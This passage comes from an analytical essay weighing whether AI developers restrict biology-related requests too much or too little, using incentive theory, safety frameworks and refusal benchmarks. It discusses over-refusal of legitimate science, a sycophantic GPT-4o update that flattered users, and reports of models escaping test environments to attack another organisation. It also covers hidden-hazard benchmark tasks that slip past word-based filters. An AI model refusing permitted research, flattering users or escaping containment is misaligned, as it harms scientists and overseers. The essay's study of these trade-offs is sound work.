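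The most direct test would be to repeat the arsenic experiment with the people who set the thresholds. Researchers could describe the same attack at two probabilities, one ten times the other, and ask where they would set the cut-off for each. The best cut-off would change by a factor of ten, so if their answers barely changed, that would be evidence of probability neglect. Because the researchers would state the size and probability of the harm, they could also calculate the best cut-off for each scenario and check whether the answers were too strict or too lax.

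## The view that developers restrict too little

People who think developers restrict too little believe that *b* usually exceeds *h* because companies reward their staff for results they can count, and satisfied customers are much easier to count than prevented attacks. They don't assume that anyone at the company is reckless. TDWI's *The Double-Edged Problem*, an article on a website for the data industry, argues that a researcher who runs into a restriction suffers a "direct loss of productivity", while the harm that the restriction prevents is "speculative", and that this difference "creates systematic pressure toward less restriction". The article offers no data and concedes that the pressure is sometimes correct. But economists worked out a mechanism that could produce this pressure long before anyone had to set limits for a chatbot.

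### Rewarding what is easy to count

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why employers so often pay a fixed wage when they could pay for results. One of their examples is a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents can be right even when the test is accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

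The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Suppose a product team has to make the model useful and also prevent rare misuse. The company can measure usefulness through usage, complaints and retention (the share of customers who stay), but rare misuse hardly affects any of those figures. The team has limited attention, so the more it gives to one task, the harder it is to spare an extra hour for the other.

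Managers pay the team a salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured improvement in usefulness. The team works on usefulness until the bonus is no longer worth the extra effort. Preventing misuse isn't measured, so the team works on it only as much as conscience or professional pride motivates it to. If managers raise the bonus, the team spends more of its attention on usefulness and less on preventing misuse, even if everyone involved still thinks that misuse matters.

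The best bonus therefore depends on both tasks. Let *v* be the value to the company of an extra unit of effort on usefulness, *m* the value of an extra unit on preventing misuse, and *s* the amount of prevention that the team drops for each extra unit of usefulness. If the company can measure usefulness exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to:

best bonus = *v* − *sm*.

Suppose *v* is $10, *m* is $8 and *s* is one half. The best bonus is $6, compared with $10 if usefulness were the team's only task. If preventing misuse is worth $30 instead of $8, the formula gives minus $5, which means the company should penalise the team for improving its usage figures. But the team could easily make those figures worse on purpose, so the sensible bonus in that case is zero.

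Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which a homeowner hires a builder. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, and working faster leaves less time for it, even a small bonus for punctuality leads the builder to abandon care. The best contract then pays a fixed fee. AI companies are unlikely to be this extreme, because many of their staff care about misuse and would keep working to prevent it. The milder general result is that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for tasks that compete with it.

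Setting a classifier's threshold involves an even more direct conflict than dividing up working hours, because loosening it both pleases customers and lets more harmful requests through. Building a better classifier takes effort, and a team that managers judge by usage would have much more reason to spend that effort on reducing false positives than false negatives.

The theory doesn't prove that companies make this mistake, because Holmstrom and Milgrom are describing what a sensible employer would do about it. Besides weakening the bonus, an employer can restrict what staff may do, or give the measured tasks to one person and the unmeasured ones to another. AI companies use the last two remedies, with safety tests that can block a launch and separate teams that focus on misuse. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group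 recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can approve or reject them. Separating the jobs therefore helps only if the leaders who make the final decision give proper weight to the unmeasured task.

Those leaders answer partly to investors, who can see revenue and growth. The argument is therefore stronger when applied to the company as a whole instead of the product team. The public would want the company to do both tasks well, but its rewards come from customers and investors, who mostly pay for the task they can observe.

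### Which mistakes the company hears about

A company usually hears about a mistaken refusal within days. The user can press a thumbs-down button, complain on a forum or cancel a subscription, and if the question is part of a benchmark, the model's score drops. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how some of these signals affect OpenAI's decisions. Before launching an update to ChatGPT, the company runs an *A/B test*, trying the update on a small number of users and looking at their ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. A version that refused more often would probably do worse in this test, even if the extra refusals were justified.

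Malicious users usually don't complain about harmful answers, because they got what they wanted. If they rate the answers at all, they will probably rate them highly, and a serious failure will then slightly improve the company's figures.

Such answers are also too rare to affect an average. Antena 3's *Chatboții AI știu să creeze arme biologice letale*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, says that ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion requests a day and that hundreds of users had asked it about biological weapons and poisons over the previous year. If 500 people each made ten such requests in a year, a week-long test on 1% of ChatGPT's traffic would include about one such request among 175 million. OpenAI did find users like these and suspended their accounts, so misuse can be detected, but a company has to look for it, whereas it receives complaints without looking.

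The same Wall Street Journal report contains the most direct evidence of pressure on staff. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the report said OpenAI executives had told employees that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Antena 3 reports that an OpenAI spokeswoman responded that the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or plans that could hurt people, tests every model for safety before release, and can detect and stop attempts to obtain dangerous biological information.

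The executives' reason is good, and a well-judged policy would rest on it too. Most people who ask about viruses mean no harm, and some are trying to cure diseases. If OpenAI's models were refusing many harmless questions, its executives were right to want fewer refusals. Both the reason and the instruction are therefore consistent with either view.

How staff were expected to carry out the instruction to refuse less often matters more. They could do so with a better classifier or a looser threshold, and loosening the threshold is quicker. In the earlier comparison, both methods removed the same number of false alarms, but the looser threshold tripled the number of malicious requests answered. If the executives also set a limit on harmful answers, they were managing both tasks, but if they set a target only for refusals, they were rewarding the part of the job that is measured, as the teachers'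 critics warned.

### An update that users liked

By OpenAI's own account, the company gave favourable figures more weight than the doubts of experienced staff when it updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

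A change in training may have been part of the cause. Developers adjust a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a new source of these scores, called a reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

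The automated tests before launch generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy. It launched the version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgement.

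This closely matches the multitask model. OpenAI could measure whether people liked an answer but had no measure of whether it was good for them, and it launched a model that pleased people at the expense of their interests. The same could happen with refusals, since users would probably prefer a model that refuses less.

However, OpenAI treated misuse differently from sycophancy even then. It says the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and that it used tests of other bad behaviour mainly to track progress. For its most capable models, it also checked whether a release could help someone create a biological weapon. A worried biosecurity tester would therefore have had more formal backing than the people who thought GPT-4o felt off.

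That backing also depends on measurement. The Preparedness Framework sets binding thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential harm. Biological and chemical weapons qualify. Nuclear and radiological weapons don't meet all five, and OpenAI commits only to heightening safeguards for them in consultation with the US government. Even in biology, the tests measure what a model could help someone do, not how many malicious users will get past its safeguards once millions of people have access to it.

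The speed of the correction also limits the comparison, though in the other direction. OpenAI noticed the problem within about two days and began withdrawing the update on 28 April, because ordinary users could see the flattery and OpenAI was monitoring their feedback. Ordinary users would not have noticed an update that made the model slightly too helpful to poisoners.

A more recent case concerns the security of OpenAI's own tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees emailed warnings to top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from their testing environments and attacked other organisations. The executives told them testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly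 when people report problems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

A release date is easy to observe, while a security weakness may have no visible effect for months. The sequence of ignored warnings, a public failure and then new rules is what we would expect from a company that neglects a danger until it can see the damage. But journalists have little reason to investigate warnings that executives heeded or that turned out to be mistaken. The case shows that OpenAI can put release dates ahead of safety concerns, but not how often it does so.

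### Matching rivals

Competition makes developers more likely to lose customers over refusals, because an annoyed customer can quickly switch to another company's model. It also reduces the benefit of refusing. In the rule for answering requests, *H* counts only the uplift that a model adds to other sources, including rivals' models, so refusing a dangerous question does little good if a rival's model will answer it.

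Even a company that fully counted everyone's benefits and harms would therefore have a reason to match a lax rival. But if every company blocks the question, the first to answer it provides all of the uplift, so under the same rule it should keep blocking. Public-spirited developers could get stuck with all-strict or all-lax limits, with each making the right choice given what the others do. Developers with *b* greater than *h* have a further problem, because each may want to answer even when all the others block.

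Two leading developers have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in early versions of its framework to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of the framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced that promise in February 2026 with commitments that depend on what competitors do.

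The new commitments to delay cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment applies when rivals without strong safety measures are close behind, which is when competitive pressure would be greatest.

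Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quotes one of its executives telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

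Anthropic's policy is firmer on biology. Whatever its rivals do, the company plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers, trusted access and rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

The plan is weaker for models that could help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing create new weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic thinks every developer of such models should have safeguards that even well-funded, well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get round reliably. But it says it can't commit to that standard unilaterally, and it promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use.

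OpenAI's clause deals with safeguards instead of pauses. In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The rewrite of the framework announced in August 2026 may change the clause.

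The condition about overall risk in effect requires that *H* be small once the rival's model is available. If OpenAI applies it strictly, the clause permits only changes that the rule for answering would also recommend. But the people who judge whether the condition holds work for a company that is losing customers to the laxer rival, and the word "meaningfully" gives them a lot of discretion. Several small adjustments could also each meet the condition and still add up to a large one.

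These clauses are good evidence that developers expect competition to affect their safeguards, but weaker evidence that any particular limit is too loose today. A company can respond correctly to its rivals while the industry as a whole restricts too little, and one company can't fix that by refusing more requests.

### What revenue leaves out

Revenue leaves out most of the benefit of some answers, which weakens the argument from measurement's assumption that commercial pressure pushes developers to answer too much. The value of a new drug, for example, goes mostly to patients and to scientists who build on the discovery. In the worked example, answering a legitimate biology question was worth $20, of which the developer counted $2. A company that cared only about revenue would still want to answer, but its incentive would be a tenth of what the public interest justifies. Its figures on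 usage and complaints are precise but cover only a small part of what is at stake.

Defenders of the under-restriction view reply that the harm is undercounted even more than the benefit. Some of the patients' benefit reaches the developer, because patients or their insurers pay the drug company, which pays for the model its chemists use. Much of the value never reaches the developer, but the victims of an attack have no similar commercial link to it. Liability, insurance and state action determine how much of their loss the developer would ever pay. The developer also receives its small share of the benefit every month, whereas the harm may never appear in its accounts.

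Competition strengthens this reply, because a refusal can cost the developer more than the answer was worth to everyone. Suppose a subscription costs $240 a year and one in a hundred blocked users cancels. Ignoring the cost of serving those users, each block costs the developer $2.40 on average, close to the $2 in the example. If one in ten cancels, each block costs $24, which is more than the $20 benefit of answering and makes the benefit weight *b* 1.2. The public loses less than $20, because a user who switches can often get the answer from the new company.

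With *b* at 1.2, only very strong fear would restore the balance. The two developers in the earlier table, whose harm weight *h* was 0.01 times the salience factor, would need a salience of 120 for *h* to equal *b*, up from 10. If only one user in a hundred cancels, a salience of 12 is enough. The reply is therefore strongest where customers leave easily, but nobody outside the companies knows how many cancel because of a refused biology question.

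The answer probably varies between customers. A drug company with a large contract can complain to an account manager, and the developer would lose a lot of money if the company left. A university virologist on a cheap subscription has much less influence, even if her work would benefit more people. Commercial pressure could therefore make the same developer too permissive with the drug company and too strict with the virologist. The virologist in Taiwan who couldn't apply for trusted access because she had no institutional account may be an example.

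Pressure to release a model can also increase restriction. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier to avoid delaying the release. The multitask model can explain this too, because a precise classifier takes longer to build than a broad one. The multitask model's firmest prediction is that developers will put too little effort into telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Whether they then block too much or too little depends partly on which mistake drives away more customers.

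Developers could let outsiders test the argument without estimating *H* by disclosing which figures their leaders review before a launch and whether the people who set thresholds earn more when usage rises. They could also publish how often leaders approve requests to loosen limits and requests to tighten them, with the evidence that staff offered each time. If leaders demanded much stronger evidence for tightening than for loosening, even when the possible harm was large, that would suggest they were favoring the measured task.

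## Whether lost scientific work can be counted

People who think developers restrict too much say that nobody sees the research a block prevents. In 2026, three groups of researchers made part of that loss visible. Each group wrote harmless and hazardous biology requests, gave both to leading models and counted the refusals. Some models refused most ordinary protein-design work in one test, while most models answered nearly every harmless question in another. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the groups asked.

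### Three tests of refusal

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set uses the same kind of protein-design task with different proteins. In one set, the task is to design a new protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin that the US government tightly controls in the dual-use version. Since the task stays the same, any difference in refusals should reflect the model's response to the target.

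The group sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models in May 2026, and a panel of other models judged the replies. Across all prompts, refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Refusals of benign prompts are a better measure of lost science. Kimi refused 91.5% of these, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three other Claude models refused about a third, and the remaining 13 models refused 6% or fewer. Taken together, the Claude models refused 10% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure but 84% of those about designing an enzyme.

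*BioSecBench-Refusal* tests *agents*, which are models that work through a task in many steps, opening files and running software. Fourteen experts wrote its tasks. The 61 Routine tasks come from published research. The 46 Red-Team tasks are fictional requests that look ordinary but have a hazard hidden in the attached data. One asks for help producing a protein, and only analysis of the sequence file reveals that the protein is toxic.

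The benchmark covers 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. They refused between 7% and 74% of the Routine tasks (published research) and between 1% and 62% of the Red-Team tasks (concealed hazards). Nearly all refused a larger share of the Routine tasks. Most refusals came from the filters that developers run around their models. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks, while the model declined 4%.

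Combinations that refused more Routine tasks usually refused more Red-Team tasks too, with a correlation of 0.91. One would expect this if the systems differed mainly in how strict they were, and much less in how well they distinguished hazards from ordinary work. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary by one of the companies behind the benchmark, attributes the pattern to wording. The Routine tasks were full of terms that filters tend to flag, such as "pathogen", and even the Red-Team tasks contained some suspicious technical language.

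Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, got a much milder result. Their benchmark has 144 harmless questions and 398 that a model should refuse to answer for the general public. They asked 52 models each question ten times, and most of the models answered more than 98% of the harmless ones. The main exceptions came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% of the harmless questions, Opus 4.7 refused 21.3%, and other Claude models refused roughly 11% to 14%.

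The harmless questions that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused clustered in subjects such as virology, biosafety and bioweapons, where a slightly different question could be dangerous. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by SecureBio, which built the benchmark, calls the over-refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode" for now.

### Why the results differ

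GPT-5.5 took all three tests, and its results differ as widely as the headlines do.

| | RefusalBench | BioSecBench-Refusal | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 47 design tasks on human proteins | 61 tasks adapted from published research | 144 questions, some of them close to hazardous topics |
| Hazardous requests | 47 design tasks on toxins or proteins from tightly regulated pathogens | 46 ordinary-looking tasks with a hidden hazard | 398 questions to refuse for the general public |
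| Form | Single prompt | Agent working with files | Single prompt |
| Tested | 19 models | 16 combinations of model and software | 52 models |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% to 91.5% | 7% to 74% | Under 2% for most models, 23.7% at most |
| Harmless requests refused by GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | About 44% | About 2% or less |

The choice of prompts probably explains most of the gap. BioTIER's harmless questions tend to be shorter and more conceptual than its hazardous ones, whereas RefusalBench's prompts request working methods. The same model could therefore answer a student who wants to know how antibodies work and refuse a chemist who wants a plan for designing an enzyme. Refusals also varied widely by task in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on laboratory work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 refused every attempt at one of its three tasks, over half the attempts at another and none at the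 last.

The groups also disagree about which refusals are mistakes. BioTIER's hazardous questions include 149 about dual-use biomedical research, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should get answers to these and the public should not. If a model refuses to answer one for a virologist with an ordinary account, the refusal counts as a success on the benchmark, but people who complain of over-restriction have this sort of work in mind.

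In the RefusalBench set described above, the dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and the benchmark's main score rewards models for refusing it. One of BioSecBench-Refusal's Routine tasks asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms, and refusing it counts against the model. The two requests are very similar, but a filter that blocked both would raise a model's score on the first benchmark and lower it on the second.

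A refusal at any step can end an agent's whole task. If each step had an independent 5% chance of refusal, an agent would finish a ten-step task only 60% of the time. Real refusals are unlikely to be independent, since a filter that accepts the first step of a project will probably accept the next one on the same subject. The share of tasks lost should therefore be smaller than 40%, but larger than the 5% a test with single prompts would show.

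The count also depends on how partial answers are scored. RefusalBench's judges could mark a reply as partial compliance if it addressed the task but left out something substantial and hedged the rest. Across the models in the main run, outright refusals made up 20% of replies to benign prompts, and adding partial compliance raises the figure to 38%. BioTIER counts a partial answer as an answer if it contains some of what the user asked for.

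The choice of models makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Half of BioSecBench-Refusal's 16 combinations used Claude, while BioTIER's 52 models include many that are old, small or lightly safeguarded. Thirteen of RefusalBench's 19 models also refused very little benign work. Both benchmarks therefore find that a few heavily safeguarded models account for most of the over-refusal. Neither shows how many scientists this affects, because a count of models ignores how many people use each one, and the strict models include some of the most capable.

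The groups' interests may have influenced the questions they wrote. BioSecBench-Refusal comes from two biotechnology companies, and LatchBio's summary quotes one of the benchmark's creators, Patrick Boyle, describing his daily experience of using AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". SecureBio works on preventing biological catastrophes, and several AI firms helped to pay for BioTIER, though the funders had no say in its prompts or analysis. These interests make it less surprising that one benchmark features published research that filters block and another features hazards that filters miss, but they don't make the measurements wrong.

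### Strict models and discerning models

A model can refuse often because it detects many hazardous requests or because it refuses everything. *Youden's J*, the same measure as CyberDualEval's refusal quality, distinguishes the two cases. It is the share of hazardous requests that a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses.

Suppose two models each receive 100 hazardous and 100 harmless requests. Model A refuses 95 of the hazardous ones and 85 of the harmless ones, so its refusal rate is 90% and its J is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10. Model B refuses 80 of the hazardous ones and 5 of the harmless ones, so its refusal rate is 42.5% and its J is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A ranking by refusal rate would put A first, although B is far better at telling hazardous requests from harmless ones. A model that refused every request, or none, would have a J of zero.

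RefusalBench contains real pairs like this. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models, but it refused nearly as many benign prompts as dual-use ones, so its J was 0.04. xAI's Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J, with 0.79, because it refused 81.7% of dual-use prompts and only 3% of benign ones.

The same calculation can show that a model has become worse when its refusal rate alone would suggest it has become safer. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that, but it refused 76.6% of benign prompts, up from 32.9%. The overall refusal rate rose from 75% to 91%, while J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. Weidener and colleagues found no gain in hazard detection to offset the extra refusals, though they did not test whether Opus 4.7 was harder to trick.

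J also has a weakness, because it depends on which requests count as hazardous. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly ask for help making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these but only 17% of the dual-use prompts. Its J is 0.92 when the openly harmful prompts are the hazardous set and 0.13 when the dual-use prompts are. A model that helped with antidotes but refused to help make poisons would also have a high J with the first set and a low J with the second. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to judge whether refusals of their harder prompts were justified.

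Whether Grok or Claude Opus 4.5 does less damage overall depends on which prompts are dangerous. Grok refused 29.9 percentage points fewer of the benign prompts than Opus 4.5 and 18.3 points fewer of the dual-use ones. If the dual-use prompts are dangerous, Opus 4.5 does less damage whenever the total harm at stake exceeds about 1.6 times the total benefit. If only the openly harmful prompts are dangerous, Grok does less damage whatever the stakes, because both models refused all of those prompts.

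On BioSecBench-Refusal, most combinations would have a negative J, meaning that reversing the filters would improve their scores on the benchmark. Reversing them wouldn't necessarily help in practice, because obvious warning signs were deliberately removed from the benchmark's hazardous tasks and suspicious vocabulary was kept in its legitimate ones. The result shows that a careful attacker could get past filters that react to words, but not that hazardous requests are more likely than legitimate ones to get through among those developers actually receive.

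BioTIER's results are more encouraging. When its creators retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, the model refused 73.5% of the hazardous questions, up from 45.5% in May, and its scores on harmless questions had changed by no more than about two percentage points. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence that safety can improve without a loss of usefulness. They may be right, but most models already scored close to 100% on the harmless questions, so this test would probably miss a new filter that left easy questions alone but blocked more enzyme design.

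### What happens after a refusal

Developers can run tests like these themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses BioTIER to look for excessive as well as insufficient refusal. Developers can also know without a benchmark that they turn away legitimate users. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 expecting a high number of false positives in biology. The claim that developers don't see their wrongful refusals is therefore too strong, but it is much harder to dismiss the claim that they don't see the consequences of those refusals.

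The harm from a refusal depends on what the scientist does next, which none of the three benchmarks measures. The following example, again with invented numbers, starts with 1,000 wrongful refusals.

| What the scientist does | Refusals | Hours lost each time | Total hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the answer from another model | 900 | 10 minutes | 150 |
| Does the work by hand | 90 | 8 | 720 |
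| Abandons the project | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |

One refusal in a hundred causes about 70% of the loss. If those ten scientists also switched models, the total would fall from 2,870 hours to about 870, but the benchmark count would still be 1,000 refusals. A model that refuses twice as often on the benchmark has not necessarily done twice the damage.

Some losses reduce the figures that a developer might use to measure them. A virologist who has learned that questions about viral replication trigger the filter may stop asking them and use the model only to edit her prose. The developer's logs then show fewer blocks, and she appears to be a more satisfied customer. If a whole department does the same, the refusal rate for its members could fall to zero when the lost benefit is greatest.

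Developers could still learn a good deal from their logs, such as how often a blocked user rephrases the question, how long the user takes to get an answer, and whether the user returns the next day. Rephrasing may not help much. In a smaller experiment, Weidener and colleagues varied the general instructions given to five models. One version described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher, and another told the model to refuse when in doubt. The Claude models' overall refusal rates differed by at most 6.7 percentage points across the four versions, so an honest explanation of who was asking would have changed little.

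Logs don't record what happens after the user leaves. Researchers could fill some of that gap by surveying scientists about which tasks they finished elsewhere or gave up. The people most willing to answer might be the most annoyed, so researchers would need to survey a random sample of scientists instead of inviting complaints. Marshall and colleagues list the "real-world cost to legitimate scientific users" among the questions for future work.

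A randomised trial would give the clearest result. Marshall and colleagues describe one that measured uplift by giving some novices a language model to help with laboratory work and giving others none. The same design could measure lost benefit. When a trusted access programme has more suitable applicants than places, the developer could choose among them by lottery. A year later, it could compare how many analyses those admitted and those turned away had finished, how long those analyses took and how many projects each group had dropped.

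Such a trial would probably still miss the largest benefits. Suppose looser safeguards lead to one additional major discovery a year for every 10,000 scientists. A trial with 1,000 scientists in each group would probably produce no such discovery in its first year, even though one might be worth more than all the hours saved. Developers could therefore measure the ordinary losses from refusals fairly well, but most of the value may lie in events too rare for an experiment to catch. Measuring *H* presents a similar problem.

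### A public-health agency in an outbreak

A case from 2026 suggests that lost benefits can attract attention, contrary to the over-restriction view's assumption that they are hidden and dull. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. People usually catch hantaviruses from rodents, and some of these viruses kill a large share of those they infect.

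That single sentence is weak evidence because it doesn't give the question, the length of the delay or any effect on patients. The researchers may have found what they needed elsewhere within minutes. The outbreak was probably the one aboard the cruise ship *Hondius* in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *CDC Takes Back Seat as Hantavirus Tests US Health Response* (2026) describes that outbreak as deadly and reports that public-health experts thought the CDC was oddly quiet and was not playing its usual leading role. If the agency responded slowly, Claude was at most one cause among several.

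Ordinary users seem to have run into the same obstacle. In a forum thread from that month, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, one person reported that Claude would discuss the virus but flagged the conversation when asked about developing a vaccine. The posts are anonymous and unconfirmed.

Although the episode is weak on the facts, it shows that a blocked benefit can be easy to picture. Readers can easily imagine a government scientist facing a deadly virus and a chatbot that won't help. Such a story could embarrass a developer as much as a transcript about poisons would, and it could raise the salience of lost benefits well above 1. It also gives executives a reason to fear blame for refusing, which the usual comparison with drug regulators leaves out.

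The case made the news because it involved a famous agency and an outbreak already in the headlines. If the same filter had blocked a graduate student studying hantaviruses in a quiet year, no newspaper would have mentioned it, even if her work would eventually have saved more people. Publicity may therefore lead developers to make exceptions for emergencies and well-known institutions while neglecting the routine research that prepares for emergencies. A company could have this bias in which benefits it counts even if its limits were about right on average.

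### When another model answers

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (Constantinides and Quick, 2026) describes a very small loss to science. Quick, a molecular biologist, wanted a report on a step in *clinical metagenomics*, which identifies microbes in a patient's sample by sequencing all the DNA in it. Most of that DNA is human, so laboratories break open the human cells with saponin, a soap-like substance, and then destroy the DNA that spills out. He asked how saponin acts on cell membranes and why the method works best in salty conditions.

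In September 2026 the two researchers gave this prompt to Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5, and four *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run it. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the others answered, and Quick graded their reports. Opus 5 scored 75%. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% at their highest effort settings. DeepSeek's report took three and a half minutes and cost five cents, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5's.

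The comparison used one prompt, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers. The effort settings also differed, and when the open-weight models ran at the "high" setting that Opus 5 used, they scored between 60% and 75%, so none beat it. Constantinides and Quick also say that Claude's filters are erratic and can change within a week, so a single refusal is a poor guide to how often Opus 5.5 blocks such work. The comparison still shows that a scientist refused by Opus 5.5 could get a good answer elsewhere for almost nothing.

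A substitute changes who bears the loss from a refusal. If another model gives nearly the same answer a few minutes later, refusing the $20 question from the earlier example might cost the public only $2. The developer would still lose $2.40 on average if one blocked user in a hundred cancelled. The benefit weight *b* would then be 1.2, so the developer would have more reason than the public to avoid the refusal. Good substitutes therefore reduce the unseen loss to science but leave the developer with lost business it can count, which favours the view that developers restrict too little.

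The developer won't always notice, though. Constantinides and Quick advise researchers to keep a backup model for tasks that Claude refuses. A biologist who follows this advice may send her questions about viruses to DeepSeek but keep paying for Claude because it writes good code. If she has a subscription, it brings in the same revenue as before. If she pays by use, the developer sees a small fall in her spending that could have many causes.

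Substitutes also help people with bad intentions. In the BioTIER tests, the most permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave a substantive answer to 379 of the 398 hazardous questions, though nobody checked whether the answers were accurate enough to be useful. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that one user, whose intentions remain unclear, turned to less restricted models after Claude refused to help with research on making a virus spread more easily. If the alternative cuts both *B* and *H* to a tenth, the cut-off *B*/*H* doesn't change. An open-weight alternative is a reason to loosen a limit only if it reduces the harm of answering by a larger proportion than the benefit.

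Switching is harder for some scientists than for others. An agent that stops halfway through a long analysis leaves behind files and intermediate results that a new model has to interpret. A hospital or government agency may allow its staff to use only approved systems, which can rule out a cheap model from another company. For the hardest problems, there may be no equivalent model to switch to. SecureBio estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Waiting four months would be a minor delay for a chemist on a ten-year search for a drug, but in a hantavirus outbreak the help would come after the outbreak was over.

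## Whether averted misuse can be counted

A scientist who gets a refusal can describe how it affected her work, but a developer can't survey people who gave up on an attack. To count a single averted attack, the developer would need to know that the blocked user meant harm, would have persisted, would have succeeded with the model's answer, and would have failed without it. Police who foil a plot may find equipment or obtain a confession, but a developer whose model declines a question seldom learns what the user did next.

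For common harms, researchers get round this problem by comparing rates. Nobody can identify the drivers whom seat belts saved, but death rates differ between people who wear them and people who don't. Large biological attacks are too rare for such a comparison. Chatbots have been in wide use for nearly four years, and no known mass-casualty epidemic has come from one. If such attacks happened at random, averaging *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be *e*^(−4*r*). That chance falls below 5%, the usual statistical threshold, only when *r* exceeds about 0.75, so the record rules out only rates above about three attacks every four years. At $10 billion per attack, the record is consistent with an expected harm of anything from zero to about $7.5 billion a year.

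The record also can't show how much safeguards have helped, because it would look the same whether they had stopped several attacks or nobody had tried. Developers and outside researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They test what models know, run trials with volunteers, ask experts to read transcripts, and watch accounts for suspicious behaviour.

### Tests of knowledge and planning

The easiest substitute for counting averted misuse is an exam. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks models to solve problems that come up in virology laboratories. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Claude went from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably beating them within a year, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

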